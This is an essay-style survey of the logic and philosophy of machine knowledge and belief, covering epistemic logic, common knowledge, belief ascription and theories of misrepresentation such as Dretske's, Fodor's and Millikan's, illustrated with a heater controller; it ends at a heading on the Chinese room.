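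This answer has some force because, if errors are impossible, no designer can make r = 1 carry the information that the room is warm. The theory therefore excludes the reversed assignment that caused trouble for McCarthy and for channel theory. But the designer still decides whether errors are impossible. If they are, r = 1 carries many pieces of information, including that the room is cold, that it is cold or it is raining, and that r = 1. The theory gives no basis for choosing "the room is cold" as what the register means. Kaelbling and Rosenschein accepted that there is generally no single best language for describing what a state carries.

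### From certainty to probability

K also does not reflect how often a sensor is wrong. A sensor that can be wrong at all does not carry the information that the room is cold, whether it is wrong 2% or 40% of the time. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, therefore developed a probabilistic version of the theory, which Rosenschein and Kaelbling described in 1990.

The difficulty was that spatial monotonicity no longer holds. Add a second and better sensor to the heater controller, one that is wrong only once in a thousand readings, and let its errors be independent of the first sensor's. When r = 1, the probability that the room is cold is 0.98. If the second sensor signals warm at the same moment, the probability becomes

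(0.98 × 0.001) / (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.05.

If r = 1 guarantees that the room is cold, nothing elsewhere in the machine can undo that guarantee, but if r = 1 only makes it very likely that the room is cold, another component can make it very unlikely. So an engineer who has proved that one module is 98% reliable can't rely on that figure after connecting the module to others.

Rosenschein and Irani's remedy was *stable probabilities*. The designer states limits on how probable a proposition is, given only part of the machine's state, and combines these limits instead of the probabilities. They built a prototype tool that derived circuits this way. A limit must hold whatever state the rest of the machine is in, so it has to allow for the worst case and can be very weak. With the accurate second sensor, the designer could guarantee only that the probability of cold is at least about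 0.05 when r = 1. With a second sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, that minimum rises to about 0.84, so a more accurate second sensor weakens the guarantee about the first.

By 1993 Rosenschein and colleagues were considering a cruder method. The machine would store a degree of confidence with each piece of information and keep adding new pieces until two conflicted. It would then discard what it had stored on that point and start again. They thought this might be good enough where evidence is plentiful and conflicts soon show up. They also noted that the probabilities depend on how the machine acts, so a designer can't finish the perception part before settling the action part.

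The more lasting approach dropped separate guarantees and had the machine store a probability for every state of the world. Researchers in control theory and operations research had developed this approach in the 1960s and 1970s for *partially observable Markov decision processes*. In these problems, an agent can't see the state of the world directly, and the next state depends only on the present one and the agent's action. The agent's *belief state* is its probability distribution over the possible states. Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra did much to bring the method into AI during the 1990s.

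The belief state changes in nearly the same way as Rosenschein's stored value. Suppose the controller starts with a probability of 0.5 that the room is cold, and that, leaving the heater's effect aside, the room has a 90% chance of staying as it is until the next reading. A reading of r = 1 raises the probability of cold to 0.98. To allow for change in the meantime, the controller then calculates

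0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884.

If the next reading is also 1, the probability rises to 0.997, and if it is 0, the probability falls to about 0.13. In Rosenschein's update rule, the machine combined two sets of possibilities and moved the result forward one step. Here the machine does the same with weighted possibilities, so no single reading has to be beyond doubt. The belief state also contains everything about the past that matters for choosing the best action, so the agent gains nothing from remembering individual readings.

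A belief state can be mistaken in a way that K can't, because the numbers 0.5, 0.98 and 0.9 come from the designer's model, which may not fit the house. In the house where the room is cold only 2% of the time, a controller that starts from 0.5 will arrive at 0.98 after one reading of r = 1, although the correct figure is 0.5.

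## Logics of what machines can know and believe, 1984 to 1997

While Rosenschein was studying what a robot's registers know, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses were studying what the computers in a network know. Network designers already argued informally, for example, that a sender can discard a packet of data once it receives an acknowledgement, because it then knows the packet arrived. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) made such arguments precise, using a kind of definition that Rosenschein and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had independently suggested to them.

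A *run* is one complete way the network could behave over time. At each moment of a run, a processor's history consists of its starting state, the messages it has sent and received, and the readings of its clock if it has one. The designer decides how much of this history counts as the processor's *view*. A processor knows that p if p is true whenever, in any possible run, it has the same view as now.

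This is K(x, p) with a processor in place of a register, and its logic is again S5. A processor whose view is its whole history never forgets. If its view is only its current state, as in situated automata, two different pasts can lead to the same view, and the processor no longer knows which happened. Halpern and Moses thought different choices of view suit different tasks. The whole history gives a processor as much knowledge as it could have, so it suits proofs that a task is impossible.

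### Common knowledge and the coordinated attack

Processors can also know things about what other processors know. Halpern and Moses wrote E p for "everyone in the group knows that p", E² p for "everyone knows that everyone knows that p", and so on. A group has *common knowledge* of p if every statement in this infinite sequence is true.

A puzzle about muddy children shows that the levels differ. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second. Before the announcement, Alice didn't know that Bob knew there was a muddy child, because if she were clean, he would have seen no mud. After it, she can reason that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes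 at once. The announcement raised their knowledge from E to E² and beyond.

In the *coordinated attack* problem, no finite number of levels of knowledge is enough. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the message arrives. A doesn't know this, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge that, and so on, with each delivery adding one level of knowledge.

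The generals can never attack, even if every message gets through. If no message arrives, they don't attack, because they had no plan to. Suppose k messages are never enough but k + 1 are. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it were lost. Since the generals must attack together, the other would attack too, though only k messages had arrived. This contradicts the assumption that k messages are never enough.

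Halpern and Moses proved that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved that if any message might fail to arrive, a group can't gain common knowledge by communicating. Its only common knowledge is what it would have had at that time without any messages, such as the time on a clock everyone can see.

Processors may fail to reach common knowledge even with reliable messages if delivery times are uncertain. Suppose two processors, R2 and D2, have no shared clock, and every message from R2 reaches D2 either at once or after exactly one second. If R2 sends a message that doesn't mention the time, it must wait a second before it knows that D2 has the message. D2 can't tell when that second began, so each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second. The processors therefore never reach common knowledge that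 R2 sent the message.

Real computers coordinate anyway because, as Halpern and Moses explained, most tasks don't require strict simultaneity. Weaker states than common knowledge are enough, such as one in which everyone learns something within a second of each other. Halpern and Moses also considered letting R2 believe that there is common knowledge as soon as it sends the message, and D2 as soon as it receives it. R2's belief may then be false for up to a second. To allow this, they gave up the principle that whatever a processor "knows" is true, and they called the resulting states beliefs.

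The generals can also accept a small risk of attacking alone. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) studied a method that the computer scientists George Varghese and Nancy Lynch had devised for this. The generals exchange messages for R rounds. One of them secretly picks a random number k from 1 to R and includes it in the messages. A general attacks only after learning k and reaching at least k levels of knowledge that both want to attack. Their levels never differ by more than one, so one attacks alone only if k equals the higher level. The probability of this is at most 1/R, or 1% with 100 rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can guarantee a lower risk if the generals must attack whenever both want to and every message arrives. An earlier proof had left open the possibility of reducing the risk to 1/(R + 1).

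### A state of knowledge that some machines cannot reach

S5 holds for every system of this kind, but a particular system may also satisfy axioms about knowledge that S5 lacks. Fagin and colleagues showed this by describing a state that S5 permits but some systems can never reach. In their model, which is close to that of Halpern and Moses, a processor's view is its current *local state*. The *global state* at any moment consists of the processors' local states and the state of the environment.

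Let p be "it is raining in San Francisco", and let Alice and Bob be two robots that observe the weather and then send each other honest messages. Suppose that:

- Alice doesn't know whether it is raining.
- Alice knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob doesn't know that it is dry.

This state is not contradictory, but the robots can't get into it. Suppose it is dry. Then neither of them knows that it is dry. But Bob could truthfully tell Alice, "I don't know that it is raining", and she would conclude that it was dry. Two robots can't discover the weather just by talking if neither had any evidence of it, so it must be raining. Alice can make the same argument, so she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the first condition.

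The argument seems to use nothing but common sense, but Fagin and colleagues found three ways to make the state reachable.

In one case, p is "the line between us is working" instead of a fact about the weather. Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, so he knows that the line works. Alice doesn't know whether it works, but she knows that if it does, Bob has her message and knows that it works, and that if it doesn't, he can't tell a broken line from her silence. The argument fails here because Bob couldn't send his reply over a broken line.

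In another case, Bob has a separate, perfectly reliable line to Alice, and p is about her line to him. He could then send the reply. But when "Hello" arrived, Bob learned something that neither of them had known before, so they can discover p by communicating.

The remaining way is to let Bob forget. Suppose again that p is about rain, and Alice knows that Bob always remembers rain but sometimes forgets that it is dry. He tells her that he knows whether it is raining. Later he tells her that he doesn't know it is dry. Either it is raining and he knows it, or it is dry and he has forgotten.

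Fagin and colleagues proved that the state is unreachable if the robots never forget, if the environment doesn't affect how the system changes once it has started, and if the robots make their first observations independently. Under these conditions, if two local states are each compatible with some weather, they can occur together in that weather. Suppose Alice is in local state a. She thinks it may be dry, so there is a possible situation in which it is dry and Bob is in some state b. By the second condition on Alice's knowledge, Bob in state b doesn't know that it is dry, so b is compatible with rain. Since a is also compatible with rain, it could be raining while Alice is in a and Bob is in b. In that situation Bob should know that it is raining, but he doesn't, because b is also compatible with dry weather.

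For such systems, S5 needs an extra axiom: if the robots' combined information rules out some state of the environment, at least one of them can rule it out alone. If any one of the three conditions is dropped, S5 is again the complete logic.

The heater controller that takes readings in pairs violates this axiom, since two readings of 1 together rule out a warm room, but neither does alone. The readings aren't independent, because if one is wrong, the other must be correct. A designer must therefore decide what a machine remembers and how its surroundings affect it before choosing a logic of knowledge for it. Machines with a fixed amount of memory generally forget, which is one reason S5 suits situated automata.

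### Logical omniscience and two remedies

In all these systems a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows. Halpern and Moses accepted this because they deliberately defined knowledge without regard to how much a processor can compute. It is a more serious problem for describing a machine that stores sentences and reasons from them, because such a machine may never draw some of the conclusions that follow from those sentences.

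In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed separating *explicit* beliefs, which an agent actually holds, from *implicit* beliefs, which include everything that follows from them. He drew on situation semantics, according to the survey page *Levesque*. Implicit beliefs are true in every possible world that fits what the agent believes. For explicit beliefs, Levesque replaced worlds with situations, which can leave a question open or support both a sentence and its negation.

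Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, offered several logics. One kept ordinary possible worlds but required awareness for explicit belief, so that an agent explicitly believes that p if it implicitly believes that p and is also *aware* of p. The designer decides what awareness means, such as having the concepts in p or being able to work out p within a certain time.

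Suppose a machine has two explicit beliefs: that the register reads 1, and that the room is cold if the register reads 1. It has concepts of the register and the room but not of pipes.

| Possible further belief | Standard logic | Levesque | Awareness of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is cold | Yes | No | Yes |
| The register reads 1, or the pipes are frozen | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pipes are frozen, or they aren't | Yes | No | No |

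In Levesque's logic, a believer can explicitly believe "the register reads 1" and "if the register reads 1, the room is cold" without explicitly believing "the room is cold". The logic treats the conditional as "the register does not read 1, or the room is cold", and it allows situations that support both "the register reads 1" and "the register does not read 1". Such a situation supports both beliefs without supporting "the room is cold". A believer also need not explicitly believe the trivial truth "the pipes are frozen or the pipes are not frozen", because a situation may support neither half. But any situation that supports "the register reads 1" also supports "the register reads 1 or the pipes are frozen". A believer therefore has infinitely many explicit beliefs about things it has never heard of.

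The awareness logic blocks those beliefs but helps less with difficult reasoning. If awareness means having the relevant concepts, a program that has the concepts of chess and believes its rules would explicitly believe the truth about whether White can force a win. If awareness instead means being able to work something out in ten seconds, the logic avoids this result, but only because of the time limit. The logic does not determine what a particular machine can derive in that time.

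Later researchers tried to improve the account of awareness. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, pointed out that the standard version can express that an agent knows it is unaware of some fact only by naming the fact. They added variables so that the fact need not be named. Song (2022) computes what an agent is aware of from the sentences it stores, so the designer no longer has to specify awareness separately.

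### Six uses of "belief"

The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley thought some of these researchers were not really disagreeing. *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI* (Hadley 1989) distinguished six ways they used the word "belief". A *belief base* here is a store of sentences on which the agent is willing to act.

| Use | An agent believes a sentence S if | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Its belief base contains S itself | Building programs that plan |
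| Intensional | It accepts the thought that S expresses, in whatever words | Describing real belief and understanding language |
| Informational | Its belief base contains S or a logically equivalent sentence | Describing the picture of the world in a database |
| Logistic | Its belief base contains S, or S follows by a logic that a computer can apply quickly | Building systems that answer in a reasonable time |
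| Rapid discovery | Its belief base contains S, or it could prove S within a set time | Labelling what a system could soon work out |
| Degrees of confidence | It gives S a certain probability | Reasoning under uncertainty |

These uses give different answers about the same agent. Suppose an agent's belief base contains "Mary has a brother". On the syntactic use, it doesn't follow that the agent believes that Mary has a male sibling. Many supporters of the intensional use would say it does follow, because the two sentences express the same thought. If we ask a friend whether some carpenters are poets, she may pause for a second and say yes. She had probably never considered the question, but it seems natural to say she already believed that some are, which fits the rapid-discovery use.

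Hadley argued that most of the uses are compatible if we treat them as tools for different jobs. Someone who wants to know what a database implies about the world has no reason to care how its sentences are worded, but someone building a planner may need to consider the wording. He made an exception for the intensional use, because its supporters mostly intend it as a true theory of belief.

He also complained that researchers switched between these aims. They rejected rival logics because logical omniscience is counterintuitive, but defended the counterintuitive results of their own logics, such as Levesque's infinitely many beliefs, by saying the logics were only meant to be useful. Hadley thought such a logic could describe at most what an agent could come to believe. But if "belief" covers whatever an agent is entitled to conclude, it is no longer clear what is wrong with logical omniscience.

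Degrees of confidence don't avoid these choices. It would be odd to say that someone believes a claim they consider 15% likely. They may believe that it is 15% likely, but we can then ask whether they also believe everything that follows from that. If their belief about the likelihood is also only a matter of probability, the same question arises again, so Hadley concluded that the agent must at some point accept an estimate.

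Differences of purpose can't explain every dispute about machine belief. Hadley observed that every use of "belief" on his list, with the possible exception of degrees of confidence, includes the syntactic one. The heater controller has no belief base, so it has no beliefs in those senses, but McCarthy would say that it believes the room is cold. This dispute is about whether a believer has to store anything like a sentence. Hadley did not claim that his list was complete, and it leaves out beliefs that an observer ascribes from behaviour.

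### Inferring beliefs from actions

McCarthy had given loose criteria for a good assignment of beliefs, but no procedure for finding one. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994) began to develop such a procedure by combining Halpern and Moses's account of knowledge with decision theory. They treat the agent as if it chose its actions rationally and ask what it would have to believe for those actions to be the best.

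In each local state, there are some worlds that the agent can't rule out. It treats some of these as *plausible*, ignores the rest, and believes whatever is true in all the plausible ones. The observer assumes a *utility*, a number for how good each outcome is for the agent, and a *decision rule* for comparing actions when more than one world is plausible. The observer then searches for sets of plausible worlds that would make the observed actions best.

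*Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (1995) gives the example of a robot that prefers shorter journeys and is looking for a can at A, B or C. The robot sets off on a path between A and B. If it thought only one place was plausible, it would head straight there, and if it thought all three were, it would take a more central path. So the observer concludes that the robot believes the can is at A or B. If the robot then sees the can at B, the observer removes A from that belief and predicts that the robot will turn towards B.

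The heater controller makes a simpler example, with two states of the room and two actions. Suppose the observer assumes these utilities:

| Action | Room cold | Room warm | Worst result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stay off | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If only a cold room is plausible, heating is best, and if only a warm room is plausible, staying off is best. If both are plausible, the best action depends on the decision rule. Under *maximin*, it is the action with the best worst result, which is heating. Under the *principle of indifference*, it is the action with the best average result, which is staying off.

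The observer sees the controller heat when r = 1 and stay off when r = 0, and works backwards:

| Assumed rule | Plausible when r = 1 | Plausible when r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Cold, or both | Warm |
| Indifference | Cold | Warm, or both |

When two answers fit, Brafman and Tennenholtz prefer the more general one, which requires fewer assumptions about what the agent has ruled out. The same controller, behaving the same way, then has different beliefs under maximin and indifference. Under maximin, it has no opinion about the room when r = 1 and believes the room is warm when r = 0. Under indifference, it believes the room is cold when r = 1 and has no opinion when r = 0.

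Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision Criteria*, analysed further rules, including *minmax regret*, which chooses the action that could fall short of the best alternative by the least. With both states plausible, heating could turn out 7 worse and staying off 6 worse, so this rule also keeps the heater off. The choice also depends on the utilities. If staying off in a warm room is worth 8 instead of 10, its average falls to 4, and the principle of indifference then favours heating when both states are plausible.

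The method therefore depends heavily on what the observer already knows about the agent. Brafman and Tennenholtz defended their assumptions by arguing that people design machines for a purpose, so it makes sense to model a machine as an agent with its designer's goals. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (1997), they also identified a class of "goal-seeking" agents to which an observer can always ascribe such a mental state, and conditions under which their criteria select only one.

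To predict what an agent will do next, the observer must also assume something about how its beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz assumed that the agent stops treating a world as plausible only when new information rules it out, and starts afresh only if no plausible worlds remain. This assumption is weak because, if an agent remembers its past states and meets a standard condition on rational choice, an observer who can ascribe beliefs to it at the start and after each fresh start can ascribe beliefs that change in this way throughout.

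Unlike K, this kind of belief can be false. When r = 1, the controller's state leaves both a cold and a warm room possible, so it doesn't know whether the room is cold. But under the principle of indifference it ignores the warm possibility and believes that the room is cold, which is false if the sensor has failed. The ascription doesn't depend on how often the sensor fails. Even if the register flipped at random, the observer would ascribe the same beliefs to the controller, because the possible worlds, the utilities and the actions would be the same.

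## How a state that carries information can be false, 1984 to 1990

A theory of belief must really connect beliefs with the world and also allow for *misrepresentation*, in which a state has a content that is false on the occasion. Dretske's information meets only the first requirement, because it can't be false. The beliefs that Brafman and Tennenholtz ascribe can be false but need no real connection with the world. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) argued that nobody had yet met both requirements. His title refers to the University of Wisconsin, where Dretske and Dennis Stampe were developing causal theories of content.

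### The disjunction problem

Suppose a state means whatever it is reliably correlated with. When r = 1 the room is usually cold, but r = 1 is perfectly correlated with the disjunction that Dretske's definition picked out, "the room is cold or the sensor is faulty". If the best correlation determines the content, r = 1 means this disjunction, which is true even when the sensor fails in a warm room. We can make any other apparent error true in the same way, by adding its cause to the content. The *disjunction problem* is to explain why r = 1 means "cold" and not "cold or fault".

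Dretske had hoped to explain how a state that carries information can be false by letting only the learning period fix the state's content. Fodor called this move "ingenious but hopeless". An engineer might train a controller during a period when, by luck, the sensor never fails. If the sensor fails a week later and sets the register r to 1 in a warm room, Dretske would call this an error, but the same fault would also have set r to 1 if it had occurred during training.

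Dretske couldn't dismiss this as something that never happened, because he defined information by laws, which also cover cases that never happen. He had relied on such cases himself when he imagined a planet with two liquids that look alike, where someone learns the word "water" from samples of only one. He held that this person's concept covers both liquids, since the other would have produced the same response. By the same reasoning, the controller learned to respond to cold or a fault.

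Fodor considered a reply on Dretske's behalf. If a fault had set the register to 1 during training, the engineer would have corrected the machine, whereas nobody would have corrected it for responding to cold. This distinguishes the two causes only by what the engineer wanted the machine to do, and Dretske can't explain content by a teacher's intentions.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in 1990. He argued that mistakes depend on correct responses, but not the other way round. A fox at dusk makes people think "dog" only because dogs make them think "dog". If dogs stopped having this effect, so would foxes. If people learned to recognise foxes at dusk, dogs would still make them think "dog".

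As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the theory, a state R means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause R.
2. Anything else that causes R does so only because Xs do, and Xs don't cause R because of it.
3. This dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the connections arose.

The third condition addresses the case of Pavlov's dogs. They came to salivate at a bell because they already salivated at food, but salivating is not a thought about food.

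Suppose someone leans a chilled can against the controller's sensor in a warm room, and the register changes to 1. We can test the theory on this case by asking whether the can would still affect the register if a cold room did not, and whether a cold room would if the can did not. If the sensor stopped responding to temperature, neither would affect the register. If a wire cage kept cans away from the sensor, a cold room still would. The can's effect seems to depend on the cold room's effect and not the other way round, so under the theory the can has caused an error, as we would expect.

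The second condition fails, however, when the damp connection inverts the sensor's signal. If the sensor stopped responding to temperature and always signalled "warm", the damp connection would still turn that signal into a 1. If we dried the connection, a cold room would still set the register to 1. Neither cause depends on the other, so the theory gives us no reason to say that r = 1 means cold.

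Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised the same objection about brains. A drug or a well-placed electrode could presumably produce the brain activity that normally goes with seeing a dog, whether or not dogs also produced it. If this is true of nearly all brain states, hardly any of them meet the second condition. Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, so a state that fails them is not strictly a counterexample, but the theory would apply to very few brain states. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, argued that the conditions aren't sufficient, at least not without relying on facts about meaning.

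Even the drink can example supports Fodor less than it seemed to. We could also break the connection between the room and the register by sealing the sensor off from the air. A can pressed against the sensor would then still set the register to 1. The room and the can both act by cooling the sensor, and the connection between the sensor's temperature and the register survives when we break either of the others. By Fodor's conditions, r = 1 therefore means that the *sensor* is cold, so the can caused no error.

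In people, the corresponding worry is that "dog" means a certain pattern of light on the retina. Fodor discussed this worry, which is weaker because people can also recognise dogs by their bark or smell, so no one pattern is always involved. But breaking the link between one pattern and the thought leaves the other links in place. There may then be no single connection on which all the rest depend, and the theory would give the thought no content.

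Several critics have also objected that the theory assumes what it is meant to explain. The obvious reason why foxes affect the brain only because dogs do is that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, which explains the dependence by the meaning. A defender can reply that the dependence need only exist, whatever produces it. The controller partly supports this reply, since we can use its wiring to explain why the can's effect depends on the sensor's response to temperature, without mentioning meaning. But the wiring only supports the meaning "the sensor is cold". To get "the room is cold", we need some reason to think that the room matters.

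### The function of indicating

The obvious reason is that the controller is *for* heating rooms. Fodor had discussed purposes of this kind in 1984. A voltmeter may read zero because there is no voltage or because its terminals are corroded, but we take the reading to mean no voltage because we know what a voltmeter is for. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with the temperature of the air and of the person's body. Since the coin isn't for measuring either, there is no reason to say that it represents one temperature and that the other merely interferes.

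Fodor also showed that calling faults abnormal, as Barwise and Seligman later did, isn't enough to explain how a state can be false. Suppose that under normal conditions r = 1 means that the room is cold. If the sensor then fails, it follows only that r = 1 would have meant this under normal conditions, not that it still does. Appealing to the sensor's function can solve this problem, because a thing keeps its function when it breaks. At that time Fodor favoured a theory based on natural functions, and accepted its consequence that beliefs formed in normal circumstances are always true.

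Dretske developed this approach in "Misrepresentation" (1986). Feser (2010) explains it with Dretske's example of a doorbell. If the wiring is faulty, the bell's ringing doesn't guarantee that anyone has pressed the button, so it no longer carries that information. We still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal this. Dretske proposed that a state means whatever it has the function of indicating, where indicating is carrying information in his strict sense. A state can fail to perform its function, so its content can be false.

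The doorbell gets its function from people, but Dretske needed functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions, and he found them in biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most teleological theories take a part's function to be what earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. The heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that can't pump still has that function.

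Under Dretske's strict standard, a state indicates cold only if it guarantees that the room is cold. If a sensor's readings have always had a small random chance of error, they never guaranteed this. Unless background conditions exclude the errors, selection can't have favoured the sensor for indicating cold, so its states could never acquire that function. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thought the failure suggested how to build a better theory.

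### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske looked for a simple natural case of error and chose certain bacteria that live in water and die in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the Northern Hemisphere, the field points down as well as north, so a bacterium that follows it swims away from the oxygen-rich surface. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up and die.

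It is tempting to say that the magnets have misrepresented where the safe water is. But whether this is an error depends on how we describe their function. Moving a northern bacterium to the Southern Hemisphere, where north is up, separates two of the descriptions that the bar magnet doesn't:

| What the magnets have the function of indicating | With a bar magnet overhead | In the Southern Hemisphere |
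|---|---|---|
| The direction of the magnetic field around the bacterium | Correct | Correct |
| The direction of the Earth's magnetic north | Wrong | Correct |
| The direction of oxygen-poor water | Wrong | Wrong |

Natural selection doesn't seem to single out any one of these. The magnets lined up with the field around them and so pointed north, which helped earlier bacteria survive by leading them to oxygen-poor water. Each step helps explain why the magnets are there. Dretske therefore concluded that the bacteria were not a clear case of misrepresentation.

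The biology is also less certain than the philosophical example suggests. In the American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation*, the microbiologist Arash Komeili says navigation is only the best guess about what the magnets are for. Some of these bacteria need a little oxygen, and the magnets seem to help them stay where there is neither too much nor too little. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes a bacterium from New England that responds to high oxygen by swimming south, the opposite of what the standard account predicts. Such findings may change our view of what the magnets do for a given species, but they don't solve Dretske's problem, because a bacterium that uses the field to find any level of oxygen must still line up with it.

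Dretske replied that a creature must be able to learn for its states to be false. The bacterium has only one way of detecting oxygen-poor water, so its state could just as well mean the cue, magnetic north, as the water. Adding a light sensor wouldn't help, since the state might then mean "magnetic north or dim light". But if an animal can keep learning new cues for the same thing, the state has no fixed list of cues to mean instead, and only the thing itself stays constant.

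Like the appeal to a learning period, this reply can't account for error in perceptual systems that are innate and can't be retrained. Slater (1990) argued in *Naturalizing Semantics* that even learning doesn't guarantee that a system can misrepresent. By 1988 Dretske appeared to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content, though he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

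### Millikan and the users of a state

Ruth Millikan instead started from how a state is used. In a 1984 book and her paper "Biosemantics" (1989), she distinguished the *producer* of a state from its *consumer*, the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger, and otherwise wasted energy. The slap therefore means danger, whatever made the first beaver produce it. In general, a state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led natural selection to preserve that consumer.

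*Teleosemantics*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher David Papineau, applies the idea to monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. According to the paper, each call is true when the monkeys' response to it helps them survive, so the first call means a leopard and the second an eagle.

Millikan's account gives a definite answer for the bacteria. The consumer is whatever makes the bacterium swim, and swimming where the magnets point helps only if there is less oxygen in that direction. As DeLancey explains in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the magnets represent the direction away from oxygen, not north. Both the bar magnet and the move to the Southern Hemisphere therefore cause errors.

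The account also works well for the heater controller, if we let its designers' purpose stand in for natural selection. The heater is the consumer of r, and running it serves its purpose only if the room is cold. A faulty sensor doesn't make it useful to heat a warm room, so the content doesn't include "or the sensor is faulty". Nor does it include "the sensor is cold", because heating a warm room isn't useful when a drink can has cooled the sensor. The account doesn't require the register to be reliable, so in the house where half of the r = 1 readings are false alarms, r = 1 still means that the room is cold.

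But the heater also fails to warm a cold room if all the windows are open, which raises the question of whether r = 1 means that the room is cold and the windows are shut. Critics have similarly asked whether, on Millikan's account, a frog's perception of prey would represent not just food but food that carries no infection and has no crow beside it. Millikan answered that differences of this kind can be part of the content only if the producer can respond to them. The controller's sensor doesn't respond to windows, so they aren't part of what r = 1 means.

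Paul Pietroski's objection, published in 1992, is harder to answer. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation puts some of them in a certain brain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. There they happen to avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the brain state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

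Millikan accepted this result. She argued that a state can represent something other than the property that causes it. Otherwise no animal could represent something as food, because nutritional value is invisible and can't cause a perception. This is a good reason to allow the difference, but it doesn't help explain the kimu's interest in the flag. Karen Neander later proposed that a perceptual state means what the perceptual system was selected to respond to, so the kimu represent red, and a frog represents a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that snaps at a pellet fitting that description therefore makes no perceptual error, even though it gets no food.

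### Design, training and selection in machines

These theories disagree about how much a machine's past matters. Under asymmetric dependence, content depends only on the connections that hold now, so two identical controllers in the same surroundings have the same contents, even if an engineer built one and the other formed by chance. On the theories that rely on past selection, the controller that formed by chance has no functions and its register means nothing.

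That is easy to accept for a heater controller, but Donald Davidson's 1987 example is more troubling. A chance collision of particles creates Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson who talks just as he does. If content requires a history of selection, Swampman believes nothing. Millikan and Neander answered that the intuition that he does have beliefs is mistaken, much as someone in 1700 might have found it natural to think there could be water without H₂O.

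If a machine has a history, the kind of history matters. If engineers design r = 1 to indicate that the room is cold, that is its function, and the disjunction problem disappears. But, as Fodor pointed out, an artifact's function depends on what someone intended it for, so the content that the theory was supposed to explain comes from the engineers' thoughts. Training leads to the same difficulty if a person decides which responses to correct.

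Selection can also work differently. Suppose a landlord fits controllers with random wiring in a thousand houses, scraps the ones in houses where the pipes freeze, and makes slightly altered copies of the rest. The landlord chooses the test but needn't know that the controllers contain a register. After many winters of this, r = 1 reliably turns on the heat when the pipes are at risk. On Millikan's account, r = 1 then means that the pipes may freeze, not that the room is uncomfortably cold. If r = 0 in a chilly room with safe pipes, the register is correct, although a tenant might think it was broken. Automatic training could have similar results if it preserves settings because of what they achieve.

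### What correlation leaves out

A sensor can also be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose the engineers meant r = 1 to show that the room is below 18°C, but the sensor always reads three degrees too low. The register is then 1 exactly when the room is below 21°C. This correlation is perfect, so the register is never wrong under a theory based only on correlation. But the register is wrong by the engineers' intention whenever the room is between 18°C and 21°C.

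Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argued that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all have trouble with errors of this kind. In her example, if nothing really had the colours we seem to see, our experiences of colour would be wrong every time. Millikan's account allows a state to be wrong often, but it is hard to see how it could allow one that has never been right, because it derives a state's content from past occasions when the state matched the world and that match helped its user.

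There is still no agreed solution to the disjunction problem. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, recounts a conversation with three philosophers who considered the whole project a failure, though the post's writer thought it had made important progress. The dispute established that correlation alone can give only states that resemble knowledge, in that they can't have a false content. For r = 1 to be a false belief that the room is cold, something other than its actual correlations must make it correct exactly when the room is cold.

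## Whether a machine's meanings are its own, 1980 to 1994

If engineers decide what a register is for, its content comes from their thoughts. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*, the kind of meaning a thing gets from others. The word "milk" on a shopping list has it, because it means milk only to people who read English. *Original intentionality* is meaning that a thing doesn't get from others. A shopper's belief that the milk has run out seems to have it, since nobody had to decide what the belief would stand for. In 1980 Searle argued that a computer can't get meanings of its own by running a program.

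### The Chinese room and the robot

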